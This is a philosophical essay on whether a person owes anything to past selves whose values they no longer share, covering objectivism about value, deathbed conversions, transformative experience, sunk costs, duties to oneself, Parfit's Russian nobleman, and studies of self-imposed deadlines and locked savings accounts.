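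Piero can correct his forecast by believing now what he expects to believe in the morning. Pierino would be foolish to prefer now what he expects to prefer later. If he will love marbles next year, he has a reason to keep the ones he has, but no evidence that he is wrong to prefer blocks today.

### If values are beliefs about what is good

Blandine might object that Pierino's tastes just changed, whereas she has come to see that physics matters more than music. People often talk this way. Pettigrew imagines a new parent saying, "Holding my baby for the first time taught me the importance of family."

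He calls the view behind such remarks objectivism. On this view there is one correct scale of how valuable things are, and a person's utilities are her best estimates of it. In symbols, the utility she assigns to an outcome *s* is

U(*s*) = Σ P(*O* is the correct scale) × *O*(*s*)

where the sum covers every scale *O* that might be correct. A change in what she values is then a change in what she believes about value.

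Pettigrew gives the example of Effie, who is 20 and might join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, while a civilian life is worth 5 either way. Enlisting is therefore also worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to her, and she is indifferent. She knows that by 30 she will be 90% confident in one of these two values for a soldier's life, with each equally likely to be the one she favours. Enlisting will then be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her, which again averages 5, so her present valuation already takes into account the later selves who will disagree with her.

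If Effie could put off the decision until she was 30, she would enlist if enlisting was then worth 8.2 and stay a civilian otherwise. She now values waiting at 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, which is better than deciding now. If values are beliefs, then a change of values can be like learning Saturday's weather, new information that the earlier self should want the later self to act on.

The objectivist can offer Fernando less reassurance, because Fernando knows which way his opinion will move. If he thinks getting older will teach him that his children should come first, he should already believe it and decline the scheme. If he thinks his judgment will merely become less reliable, like that of someone who has eaten the mushrooms, he should sign. Pettigrew says we naturally see the case in the second way.

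Blandine's case has a similar problem, because Pettigrew mentions no experience or argument that taught her anything about music. Objectivists can treat a change in values as learning only if the person had something to learn from, so they may conclude that her new opinion deserves no more trust than her old one.

Fernando's partner, Franklin, also wants to give to charity. He knows that by retirement he will value education above health, and he thinks that ranking and his present one are both reasonable. Pettigrew says that an objectivist Franklin should treat what he knows about his later opinion as evidence, adjust his present opinion as far as that evidence warrants, and act on the result. His other selves will have no cause for complaint, because they were all seeking the same truth and he used their opinions as evidence about it.

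To explain why this wouldn't satisfy them if values are not beliefs, Pettigrew compares two groups. In one, everybody wants the same things but holds different beliefs. The person who decides for them listens to everyone, updates her beliefs and does what seems best. Some of the others may think she judged badly, but she has not been unfair to them. In the other, people want different things. If the person deciding for them learns what they want and then serves only her own values, they can justly complain that she has ignored theirs. The same distinction separates news about the weather from a new taste for staying indoors in the party example.

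Pettigrew rejects objectivism because it requires too many facts. He accepts that some things are objectively better than others, since nearly everyone agrees that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But objectivism also requires a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better it is, which he finds extremely implausible. If he is right, many changes of value leave a person no closer to any truth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly says that when people's preferences change through drift, an act of will or a personal transformation, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones.

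Equating desires with beliefs about the good also raises a technical difficulty. The philosopher David Lewis argued that the simplest form of this view conflicts with standard decision theory, and others have extended his results. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004) considers ways round these results, one of which is to say that what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. But an objectivist who said this would lose the advantage over Pettigrew, because music could then have been good for Blandine at 15 and physics good for her now, without either self having learned anything that the other had got wrong.

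Kauppinen's cult case fits a more moderate position, on which only some changes of value are mistakes. The man who gives up solar cells to fill a lake with trash has made his values worse, but Blandine hasn't, unless physics is a bad thing to value.

### Deathbed conversions

Before we ask whether a person's past or present values should take priority, we need to know that their values have really changed. Pettigrew compares two people who ask for a priest. The first, Bill, has been an atheist all his life, and he cares greatly about facing death with dignity and without religious comfort. On his deathbed he is terrified, and he wants a priest's blessing and the hope of heaven.

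Brandt attributes an example of this kind to Parfit and James Griffin, who thought it showed that past values can count. If only present and future values matter, Bill should send for the priest, because he has minutes to live and will not change his mind again. Many people find this hard to accept. Brandt replied that Bill could ignore his new desire for a priest because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if Bill ignores his present desire because it isn't ideal and his old ones because they are past, he has no values left on which to base his decision.

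Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed. He suggests that a tempted person keeps her values while something else interferes with her actions. Someone with a fear of flying may likewise take a long journey by land, although she believes that a crash is very unlikely. Economists often treat temptation as a brief change of preference, but Pettigrew thinks this misses the feeling of being pulled in two directions. If someone's preferences simply switched when the chocolates came round, she would eat one without inner conflict. On this account, Bill still values his integrity above comfort, but terror is pushing him to call the priest. His present values are the reason he should not call, so there is no need to appeal to his past ones.

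Brenda was an atheist too. On a visit to the Vatican she saw Michelangelo's *Pietà*, was profoundly moved, and went back every day to see it. By the end of the trip she had found God. On the way home she is badly hurt in a car accident, and as she lies dying she asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks most of us would say she may ask for one. Her conversion was as recent as some temptations are, but she converted calmly, at a time when she expected to live for many years.

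If Bill had recovered, he would probably have been embarrassed about the priest, whereas Brenda would have gone to church. How a person would react after recovering seems a better guide than inner conflict, because a sincere convert may also feel torn, and a tempted person may give in without a struggle.

The distinction matters for self-binding because it determines which self an ally should help. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024) presents an economic model of people whose preferences may change between gathering information and acting on it. It suggests judging how well they did by their earlier preferences if they gave in to temptation, and by their later ones if illness or parenthood changed their circumstances. Bill's friends could keep the priest away under the first rule, while Brenda's should send for him under the second.

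The cases support the claims of past selves less than Parfit and Griffin hoped. We side with the younger Bill because his wishes reflect what the dying Bill still values. Brenda's values changed, and most people side with her later self. Her earlier, atheist self would surely have objected to the priest. That objection may still count for something, but the intuition that she may have her priest suggests it isn't strong enough to stop her.

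### Experiences that change both at once

Some experiences teach a person what something is like, which she could not have learned any other way, and also change her deepest preferences. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls these transformative experiences in her 2014 book of that name. Having a child is the usual example.

Pettigrew says he has struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt. As a parent he would have less time for his friends, which he would dislike given what he values now. But he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with a new child more than time with their friends, although they like their friends as much as ever.

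The test of whether the earlier self would have agreed is hard to apply when we can't give that self the facts without also giving it new values. Alex could explain the trouble with play pumps in a short presentation, but no presentation could show Pettigrew what it is like to comfort his own child. He would have to experience it, and the experience might also give him the new values.

Another of Pettigrew's cases suggests that it is too generous to treat the whole change as learning and side with the parent. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk, and at present she would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love the child so much that she prefers having had this child to any other.

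Before she chooses, Deborah knows about the virus and knows that she would love her child. If she conceived now, her later self would know a particular child whom she doesn't yet know, but if she waited three months, she would come to know and love that child too. Since she would be glad of whichever child she had, her gladness doesn't show which choice is better. The earlier self is right to wait, even though the later self would have had experience that the earlier self lacks.

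Cheragh, who is thinking of writing a novel, faces the reverse problem. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so that the book would meet her present standards but not her new ones. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen otherwise. An objectivist can say that writing would teach her what good novels are like, while someone who thinks standards are a matter of taste will say it would only make her harder to please. They could agree on everything that would happen to her and still disagree about whether the later Cheragh knows better.

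### Four causes of a change in values

In a review of earlier work, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) lists habit, visceral urges, maturation, conditioning and social influence among the reasons people's values change. The cause of a change matters a great deal on some views about past selves and hardly at all on others.

A change caused by **argument** is the closest to learning. Suppose a friend persuades Blandine, without telling her any new facts, that what she loved in music was its order, and that she will find more of it in physics. If the same argument would have persuaded her at 15, her earlier self has no more grounds for complaint than Alex's does, and a defender of symmetry can let her switch to physics. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* gives the earlier self a reason to welcome such arguments. It treats refining one's values as different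 from learning facts, and proves that in its model a person can expect to gain by refining her values before she chooses. Pettigrew is more doubtful. He asks whether, once someone's values are consistent, we should judge any improvement by the old values or the new ones. Blandine could answer that she judges it by the old ones, but only if her younger self wanted to be open to argument.

Those who think that only the present self decides would let her revise her plan because the argument convinces her now. Holton would too, unless it convinced her only because she wanted to get out of practising. Under resolute choice, she may revise the plan only if the original plan allowed for a change of mind.

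**Ageing** usually gives no reason to prefer the new values to the old. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites studies in which people's personalities changed over adulthood in ways consistent with greater self-control and more long-term thinking. An older Fernando may therefore be better at carrying out what he values, but this doesn't show that his children have a better claim to the money than the charities do. A defender of symmetry who lets the young Fernando make a claim on his older self must give some weight to outgrown values. On Pettigrew's view, the older man should weigh both sets of values. Kauppinen would ask which use of the money was more worthwhile, and let the older man's aims prevail if both were equally so. Strotz would let the young man sign the form and the old man look for a way out of it. A resolute Fernando would go on giving, provided that he treated the plan he made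 when young as the starting point.

**Manipulation** causes the most trouble for the view that only the present self decides. Suppose a recruiter had secretly given Blandine a drug that made her love physics. Under Hedden's principle of Synchronicity, what she should do depends only on her present state of mind, so the drug matters only through what she now believes and cares about. If she never finds out about it, or if it also left her unconcerned about where her desires came from, the principle gives her no reason to go back to music. The other views can do better. Someone who adds up the values of different selves could give the drugged self little or no weight, and a resolute chooser would keep to the plan she made before she was drugged. Kauppinen's preference for present aims would need an exception, since physics is as worthwhile as music however she came to love it.

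Manipulation isn't always a reason to side with the earlier self, however. In Kauppinen's first version of the cult example, the boy's upbringing gave him his wish to fill the lake, and meeting outsiders freed him from it. If he still honoured that wish as a man, he would be doing what the cult raised him to do.

When a person changes her values by her **own choice**, her earlier self may have agreed to the change in advance. Giang values seriousness in everything and has no time for jokes, but he wishes he cared slightly less about seriousness. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will become more like hers. The later Giang can then waste an afternoon joking and truthfully say that his earlier self wanted this, although he has learned no new facts. Pettigrew doesn't think that a wish about one's own values should always win, since Giang could equally resolve the conflict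 by giving up the wish to be less serious. But if Giang acts on the wish, a defender of symmetry can't object on his earlier self's behalf.

The agreement is less clear if the change is a side effect. Aneri can join the police or work in conservation for her local council. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and with her current values she would find police work frustrating. But she expects that the job would make her value conformity more, and that she would then be slightly more content than in conservation. If she joins knowing this, she has little reason to complain that her later self likes following orders. She may still object if that self drops a project of hers that had nothing to do with the job.

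Aneri could also think that any change that leaves her satisfied must be an improvement. In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) discusses whether someone who wants a good life may just as well change her desires as change the world. If so, a musician who can't find a band could solve her problem by learning to love physics. Blandine at 15 would have refused that solution, because she wanted to make music, not just to want whatever she could get. A resolute or updateless chooser who used the 15-year-old's utilities would refuse it too. If only the present self decides, the 15-year-old may refuse it and the later Blandine may be glad that she accepted.

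## Whether anything can be owed to a past self

If Blandine's values changed without her learning anything, her earlier self seems to have a legitimate complaint when she turns down the band. But people who have a claim on us can usually benefit if we meet it and can release us from it. Blandine at 15 can't benefit from anything that happens now, and nobody can ask her to release her older self.

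### When a fulfilled wish does someone good

Suppose Blandine wanted a life in music from age 10 until 18. She joins a band without much enthusiasm, and it becomes a success when she is 25. If getting what she used to want benefits her at all, there are several views about when she benefits.

| View | When Blandine benefits |
|---|---|
| While she has the wish | Between 10 and 18 |
| When the wish comes true | At 25 |
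| Only when she has the wish and it is also true | Never |
| At no particular time | Her life as a whole goes better |

The girl who practised gets something only under the view in the first row. Dorsey accepts that view for projects. In *Prudence and past selves*, he argues that we can benefit our past selves in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate these benefits.

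One reason to place the benefit in the past is that at 25 Blandine doesn't care whether the band succeeds, so it would be odd if her life improved then. Another is that a poet who dies a month before her book comes out can't be better off afterwards. If publication benefits her at any time, it must be while she was alive, and the obvious time is when she was hoping for it.

In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen argues that a concert at 25 could improve a girl's life ten years earlier without causes that work backwards. The paper uses an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. Someone who knew everything that happened in 1618 still couldn't have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because the next three decades made that true, though they didn't cause anything to happen in 1618.

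Danto's example shows that facts about the past can depend on later events, but it doesn't show that anyone's welfare can. To argue that welfare can, Kauppinen imagines two students who worked hard for an entrance exam. Alex learned a great deal and got in, while Bert couldn't grasp the material and was rejected. Both died before hearing their results, perhaps equally sure that they had passed. Kauppinen thinks that Alex's life went better in one respect. Many people will agree, but the students differed before the examiners decided anything, because Alex had understood the material and Bert hadn't. A cleaner test would use two students who wrote equally good papers, with the examiners tossing a coin for the last place. It is much less clear that the winner's weeks of study went better for him than the loser's did.

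Another objection is that when Blandine was 15, nobody could have known how well her life was going. Her days would have felt the same whatever the band did later, so someone who thinks only pleasure and pain matter will deny that she gained anything.

The view may also give weight to too many old wishes. If fulfilling a wish is enough to benefit the person who had it, Brandt's man could do his boyhood self some good by riding the roller coaster at fifty. Kauppinen finds this very implausible, and holds that past preferences don't count in themselves. But he thinks past work towards a worthwhile aim does count. Suppose someone has given up trying to publish his poems, and a friend now persuades a publisher to take them. Kauppinen thinks the friend has acted in the poet's interest, because the poet's earlier efforts are no longer in vain. On this version, Blandine's past self can still benefit,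 but Hare's boyhood self can't, since he only wished to drive trains.

### The sacrificer's dilemma

Even if Blandine can benefit her past self, it doesn't follow that she owes it anything. Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle gives one possible reason for a debt, which is that she now benefits from sacrifices her earlier selves made. Ben Bradley's CV (2024) lists four talks from 2023 called "The Sacrificer's Dilemma", a title that would fit a dilemma about repaying such sacrifices.

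Suppose that staying in to practise made Blandine 10 units worse off when she was 15, and that a successful career in music would benefit her at 15 by the same amount.

If Blandine turns down the band, the girl gave up 10 and got nothing for it. That was a sacrifice, so Blandine has a reason to repay her by joining. If Blandine joins and the band succeeds, the girl gets her 10 back and is no worse off overall, so she made no sacrifice and there was never anything to repay. Blandine therefore has a reason to join only if she doesn't join.

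When you repay an ordinary debt of five dollars, you no longer owe the money, but it is still true that you owed it until then. If Blandine repays the girl, however, she makes it true that she never owed the girl anything.

This isn't a contradiction, because Blandine will either join or not, and each case is consistent. But the reason can't help her decide. Once she is sure that she will join, she has to conclude that she owes nothing, and if that changes her mind, she owes the debt again.

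A natural reply is that the girl's hardships were real even if Blandine later made up for them. Her evenings alone were lonely, and success at 25 doesn't change that. Similarly, a driver who breaks someone's leg and pays full compensation has still broken the leg. The victim was owed the money because of the injury, whether or not he ended up worse off overall. If Blandine's debt likewise depends on what the girl went through at the time, it exists whatever Blandine does.

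This escapes the dilemma, but it makes the debt harder to justify. The driver owes compensation because he caused the damage, whereas the present Blandine did nothing to the girl. People also make many sacrifices that nobody owes them for. If a man gives up his lunch hour to queue for concert tickets, gets them and enjoys the concert, nobody owes him anything. The girl, too, was pursuing her own ambition, so a defender of the debt needs to explain why her sacrifices put her later self under an obligation.

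The dilemma also arises only if joining the band would repay the girl in full. If joining would benefit her by only 6, the girl makes a sacrifice either way, ending up 4 behind if Blandine joins and 10 behind if Blandine doesn't. But it would be strange if Blandine had a stable reason to repay most of a debt but no stable reason to repay all of it.

Those who think that people benefit only when their wishes come true avoid the dilemma. But on their view, the band's success does the girl no good, so Blandine has no way to repay her.

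Blandine could instead stop thinking in terms of repayment. If Blandine refuses to join, the girl's work will achieve less. That remains a reason to join even if she is certain to do so, just as a gardener still has a reason to water a plant he is certainly going to water. But she would then be joining to avoid wasting past effort, which economists warn against.

### Sunk costs

A sunk cost is a cost you can no longer recover, and economists say rational people ignore such costs when they choose. Suppose you paid $120 for a ticket to see one band tonight, and someone gives you a free ticket for another band you would much rather see. Nobody wants to buy your first ticket. The $120 is gone wherever you spend the evening, though you may feel tempted to use the first ticket so that the money doesn't go to waste.

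Kauppinen agrees that you should see the band you prefer, but he thinks the usual explanation goes too far. He quotes a behavioural economics textbook's conclusion that "things that happened in the past matter only insofar as they affect future outcomes". Standard decision theory doesn't support this, because it requires only that preferences be consistent. You could consistently prefer seeing the worse concert and using your ticket over seeing the better one and wasting the ticket.

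Kauppinen explains what is wrong with that preference by following the philosopher John Broome, who argued that preferring one option to another is rational only if they differ in some good or bad respect. Using the ticket does not make buying it a better investment. Kauppinen therefore defines a past investment as a sunk cost if and only if nothing the person can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for her.

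Some past efforts are not sunk on this definition. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, a lawyer who nearly ruined his life with drink and drugs in his twenties. Two charities offer him jobs, one helping immigrants and the other helping young people in the inner city, many of whom have substance abuse problems. He would be equally happy and successful in either job and do as much good. Kauppinen thinks Jerry still has a reason to choose the young people, because what he went through would then help him do something worthwhile. Jerry would have this reason even if a pill made him forget his past, so it doesn't depend on his feeling better about that past.

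In another case, Kathy has spent nine years leading a successful campaign against a company's genetically modified cattle feed. The company offers her a splendid laboratory, but if she accepts, she will have to abandon the campaign, and the company will soon undo its results. Kauppinen thinks she has a selfish reason to refuse, on top of any moral one, because accepting would destroy her own achievement.

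He also thinks effort makes success better for a person and failure worse. Ellie plans an expedition to Peru for months and digs up a complete dinosaur skeleton after two weeks of hard work. Florence gets one because a stray dog keeps bringing her bones in exchange for sausages. Finding the skeleton improves Ellie's life more than Florence's, and failure would have been worse for Ellie.

This last idea brings Kauppinen close to endorsing the behaviour that worries economists. Someone who has worked on a novel for ten years has more to lose by giving up than someone who has worked on it for one, so other things being equal she has more reason to continue. Kauppinen can say that this holds only if the novel is worth writing and she has a real chance of finishing it. He gives similar advice about relationships. Someone who is sure that theirs will never improve should leave and forget the years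 they put in, but if it may be about to improve, it is less clear what they should do. But people who have put years into something are poor judges of whether it is about to improve.

Blandine's years of practice pass Kauppinen's test, since joining the band could still make them count for something. But so do her years of schoolwork, which would count for more if she studied physics. Dorsey thinks we can benefit a past self only by making its projects succeed or satisfying its attitudes. Kauppinen disagrees, and sides with the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who observed that people adopt new aims that give significance to what they have already done. Jerry's project in his twenties was getting drunk, and helping addicts can give those years significance without completing that project. Blandine might likewise recover some of the value of her practice by studying the physics of musical instruments.

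Kauppinen defends giving weight to past effort, but he doesn't treat that effort as creating a debt. He appeals to self-interest, since on his view the past that Blandine would improve is her own. He adds that people who undermine their own achievements for something much less important show a lack of self-respect, unless they had sufficient reason to change their minds about what is worth pursuing. Most people would not describe that lack of self-respect as an unmet debt.

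A debt seems to need two parties. Some economists and philosophers have therefore compared a person's selves to people who cooperate for mutual benefit. LSE's *Negotiating with Myself* (2016) doubts that this comparison holds, however the selves are understood. In its example, someone decides to travel to a conference only because she plans and expects to resist the city's temptations. When she arrives, she no longer thinks prudence is good. If she thinks of her past self as another person, she might conclude that she owes that person her good behaviour. But in ordinary life, a person who is owed something can also waive the debt.

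### Letting oneself off

If you owe a friend five dollars for a coffee, you have to pay unless your friend says not to bother. If you owe the money to yourself, you can say so whenever you like. The philosopher Marcus Singer turned this into an argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out:

1. If one person has a duty to another, the other has a right against them.
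2. Anyone who has a right against someone can give it up and release that person from the duty.
3. Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If all three are true, nobody can have a duty to themselves. Hobbes had already argued that a sovereign who can repeal laws whenever he pleases is not bound by them. Singer concluded that a promise to oneself is only a way of saying that one is determined to do something.

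Some philosophers reply that having the power to end a duty doesn't mean it has ended. G. A. Cohen said that a law he made for everyone, including himself, would bind him until he repealed it. Connie Rosati makes the same point about promises. Someone who has promised an easy-going friend a lift still has to turn up unless the friend has let them off, even though the friend would do so at once if asked.

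But the driver has to telephone the friend before staying at home, and it is hard to see what would replace that call when the promise is to oneself. The philosopher Daniel Muñoz thinks choosing to break the promise is enough, because a person who chooses to do something to herself agrees to it. He calls such rights "finkish", a term philosophers have used for a glass that would be fragile if it didn't turn to stone whenever something was about to hit it. On this view, Blandine can hold a right against herself, but it disappears whenever she is about to violate it. The philosopher Paul Schofield compares someone with such a duty to a prisoner who has the keys to her own handcuffs.

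Muñoz accepts that these duties give people no reason to comply, but thinks they still matter because people can use them to defend what they do. He imagines that Amanda could save a stranger, Bert, by crushing her own arm. If someone reproaches her for not doing it, she can answer that it is her body and she isn't willing to harm it. Duties to oneself would then explain why people are allowed to refuse some sacrifices. On a view like this, Blandine's promise to herself could never require her to join the band, but it might help her answer people who say she ought to become a physicist because the world needs physicists.

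Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, finds this defence circular. Amanda appeals to a right to justify her refusal, but on Muñoz's account she has the right only because she refuses. Schaab also thinks that a duty must give the person who has it a reason to comply, because otherwise we could not blame anyone for ignoring it. In his example, Francis finishes a masterpiece, and his older brother mocks it. Francis destroys the painting to win his brother's approval and later blames himself. If destroying the painting also cancelled his duty to keep it, he would have nothing to blame himself for.

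Schaab argues that people can release themselves, but not just by choosing to. He describes Yuliya Kanygina's proposal, which requires the person to endorse the decision on reflection. Under this proposal, a leading scientist who injects himself with an experimental drug after careful thought has released himself from a duty to avoid harming himself, but a medical student who does so out of bravado has not. Schaab himself thinks people owe duties to themselves in particular roles. If a man owes it to himself as a philosopher to work on a paper, he can't cancel the duty just because he feels like playing video games, since that desire isn't part of his outlook as a philosopher.

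Either proposal could let Blandine hold herself to her practice on evenings when she feels lazy, and both allow for excuses. Schaab discusses a man who promises himself that he will save up for a laptop, then gets a pay rise that lets him buy it at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaab thinks the man can now release himself from the promise, even if he couldn't before, and that this doesn't show he was never bound.

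Neither proposal gives much help to a self that Blandine has left behind. By Kanygina's test, she could release herself from her old ambition once she had thought it over and still preferred physics, although two weeks might be too soon. On Schaab's view, she owed her practice to herself as a musician. If she no longer thinks of herself as a musician, it is unclear to whom she still owes it. Schaab's philosopher is different because he is a philosopher and a gamer at the same time. This is why Schaab says people owe such duties to their present selves.

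### Duties to another point of view

Schofield tries to preserve people's power to release themselves from a duty while preventing them from using it at the wrong moment. He thinks people persist through time but see things from different perspectives as their interests and aims change. Suppose Schaab would rather play video games today than work on a paper, but in two months he will regret playing because he missed the deadline. From that later perspective, he could fairly demand that he work today. Only someone with that perspective can drop the demand, and Schaab doesn't have it yet, so he can't release himself today.

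If this works for future selves, it might also work for past ones. Blandine no longer sees her life as she did at 15, so she could not cancel what she owed her 15-year-old self.

One of Schaab's three objections is that our choices can affect which perspectives we come to have. If he worked on the paper, he might get tired of it and stop caring about the deadline. The regretful perspective would then exist only if he played games, so he could hardly serve its interests better by working. This objection applies only to duties to future selves. Nothing Blandine does now can change what she cared about at 15, so duties to her past self would have a more stable basis than duties to any future one.

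Schaab's second objection applies to past selves as well as future ones. It is reasonable to agree to painful surgery next month if it will spare you more suffering later. But most people think it would be wrong to force the same surgery on one person to spare several others smaller harms, even if those harms added up to more. If we related to our other selves as we do to other people, we would have to treat the surgery as a wrong to next month's self. Schofield replies that he has not said how demanding duties to oneself are. Schaab answers that Schofield must make them much weaker than duties to others, and then explain why they are weaker if the two relations are alike. Similarly, Blandine would have to be allowed to give up her old project for a large enough gain later in her life, though she would not be allowed to sacrifice a stranger's project for that gain.

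The last objection is about whether one self can release another from a duty. Blandine at 15 could have released her later self only in advance, before there was anyone for the duty to bind. Schaab doubts that this would count as a release, although it might prevent the duty from arising. A future self can forgive the man who played video games only after he has played them, and forgiving him then can't make his choice right. Schaab asks whether there is really a power of release if nobody can ever successfully use it.

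This is also a problem for Alex, who stopped giving to the play pumps because his younger self would have agreed if he had known the facts. Schofield himself says that you may not walk into someone's home just because they would have let you in if you had asked. So if Alex owed his vow to his younger self, predicting that self's agreement would not release him. Alex needs to say instead that he vowed only to help people, so the vow lapsed by itself when the charity turned out to do harm. This seems right, but it doesn't help Blandine, whose wish to be a musician did not depend on anything she has since found to be false.

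Schaab finally argues that distance in time isn't what makes a duty binding. Suppose the man's future self could release him by travelling back in time or by telepathy. He would still be bound until it did, just as he would be if the duty were to another person. Schaab sees no important difference when both perspectives belong to the man today, one as a philosopher and one as a gamer, since the release must still come from the right one. If he is right, anyone who believes in duties to past or future selves should also believe in duties to the present self. The 15-year-old would have no special authority merely because Blandine can no longer consult her.

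### The nobleman's wife

The best-known example of a commitment to a past self involves a second person. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the original version of the Russian nobleman's story. A young nobleman will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

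Years later he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him keep the land. Parfit thinks she could plausibly regard herself as still bound. She may feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married, and that nothing her husband says now can excuse her.

Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If her husband is the same person who received the promise, he has now released her. But he asked for the promise to guard against this very request, so if the request releases her, the promise could never have served its purpose. He also told her in advance not to treat the later man as the one she had promised. If she takes him at his word, her middle-aged husband can no more release her than a stranger could, and only the young man could do so.

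The young man can never release her from her promise. If his ideals had survived, he would not want to release her, and if they are gone, he no longer exists. Her promise is now like one made to someone who has died. Some philosophers accept that such promises can still bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Kading used the rights of the dead to argue that someone can hold a right without being able to release anyone from it. But even promises to the dead seem to weaken when circumstances change a great deal. If the peasants no longer wanted the land, the wife would have nobody to ask whether she should keep her word.

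If the young man and the older man are different people, the young man has given away an estate that will mostly belong to somebody else, which is what Strotz's brother did to his heirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the nobleman as an example of what Schofield thinks people owe it to themselves not to do, because he restricts his future self's choices. So the theory that gives the young man a claim on his later self also gives the later self a claim against him, and his wife has to choose between the two claims.

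The same separation would affect the couple's other commitments. If the older man is not the one who received her promise, it is hard to see why he should have to keep the young man's promises to her or repay the young man's debts. It would be unfair for the wife to treat her husband as a new man when he asks for his land but still hold him responsible for those debts. Ideals also usually fade gradually. If he asked for the land when he had only half lost his ideals, she would have to decide whether enough of the young man remained to release her from her promise.

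She could avoid all this by saying that her husband is still the same man and that he gave up his right to release her. But unlike Schelling's drunken guest, he will never be glad that she refused him. The test that Burri applied to Fernando also applies here, since many readers who want this wife to hold firm would want a young reactionary's wife to give way if he became a socialist at fifty.

Even if the wife is still bound, this doesn't show that her husband is. She made the promise, and she has not changed her mind. He may ask her to release him, and be annoyed when she refuses, without breaking any promise of his own. In Blandine's case, no one else made such a promise to her past self.

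Suppose that the young nobleman had been unmarried and had promised only himself that he would give the land away. If he is one person throughout his life, the older man both made and received the promise, so he can release himself, subject to whatever conditions Kanygina or Schaab would impose. If the older man is a different person, he can't release anyone, but he wasn't a party to the promise either, because the young man made it to himself.

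## Whether earlier selves judge better: the evidence

Even if Blandine owes her earlier self nothing, she might do well to follow its decisions if it judged better than she does now. For Verbeek, resolutions have authority for this reason, much as a doctor's advice has authority for a patient who knows less. How well earlier selves judge is partly a question of fact. They may be wrong about how they will behave, choose a commitment device too weak to hold them, or fail to foresee what they will come to care about.

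Economists have tested people's foresight about their own behaviour by offering them commitment devices and checking later what happened.

### Deadlines people set for themselves

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, studied 99 professionals who had to write three short papers for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One section of the class had fixed deadlines, spread evenly over the course. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start and could not change them. In both sections, students lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late.

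Students got no reward for setting early deadlines, because the instructor gave no feedback until the end of the course and they could finish early without promising to. A student who trusted her later self would therefore have made all three papers due on the last day, but only 27% did. On average, students made the first paper due about 42 days before the end of the course, the second 26 days and the third 10 days.

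These students seem to have known they would procrastinate, but they did not deal with it very well. Their papers averaged 85.7, compared with 88.8 in the section with fixed deadlines, and their final projects averaged 77, compared with 86. Most of the difference in paper grades disappeared when Ariely and Wertenbroch looked only at students who had spaced their own deadlines roughly evenly. This suggests that the others had picked bad dates, although people who space their work evenly may just be better organised. The experiment also assigned whole sections, not individual students, to each arrangement, so another difference between the sections could have affected the grades.

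A second experiment avoided that problem by assigning 60 students at random. They had three weeks to proofread three meaningless texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for every error they found and lost a dollar for every day they were late. An earlier version of the paper, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2001), gives the averages.

| Deadlines | Errors found, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One text due each week | 136.1 |
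| Chosen by the student | 103.5 |
| All three due at the end | 69.6 |

On these figures, a student's earlier self did better than nobody but worse than an experimenter with a calendar.

The proofreading result did not replicate. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2024), which *Psychological Science* published in July 2026, repeated the experiment with 120 people and twice the pay. The three groups hardly differed in how many errors they found, how late they were or how much they earned. It also found oddities in the original data. For example, students who found many errors in one text were hardly more likely than others to find many in the next, whereas in the new data the two scores were closely related. The replicators acknowledge that changes to the procedure, such as working on a screen, could explain the different results, but they think the changes were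 minor. They also cite two other studies in which deadlines or intermediate targets made people perform worse.

In the replication, 37 of the 40 people who could set their own deadlines set one for each of the first two texts. So people still wanted to bind themselves, but there was no sign that doing so helped.

Many participants also misjudged whether they would do the work at all. They had come to the laboratory, listened to the instructions and agreed to take part, yet 51 of the 120 never submitted the first text, and 19 of those never logged in again. The 51 could have collected another $5 by submitting three blank answers, which took about 30 clicks. In the original study, all 60 students finished all three texts.

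### Locked savings

A person who sets a bad deadline can lose marks, while the main drawback of a locked savings account is that its owner can't get at the money. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a trial run with a rural bank in the Philippines, which offered such an account to 710 of its clients. Each client chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw anything until then, except in an emergency such as a hospital stay. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so clients who trusted themselves to save had little reason to want it. Of the 710 clients, 202 (28%) opened one.

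After a year, clients offered the lock had added an average of 411 pesos more to their savings than a control group. This was only about $8, but it was roughly four-fifths of what they had held at the start. The average increase is uncertain because a few large savers influenced it heavily, and it was not reliably higher than in a third group, which the bank had only visited and encouraged to save. Whether a client's savings rose at all is a steadier measure. Clients offered the lock were about 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to increase their savings, and about 6 points more likely than those who had only been encouraged.

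Half of the people who opened an account never deposited more than the opening 100 pesos. They had bound themselves not to withdraw money, but nothing required them to add any. Their earlier selves had foreseen that they would be tempted to spend their savings, but overlooked that they might not make further deposits.

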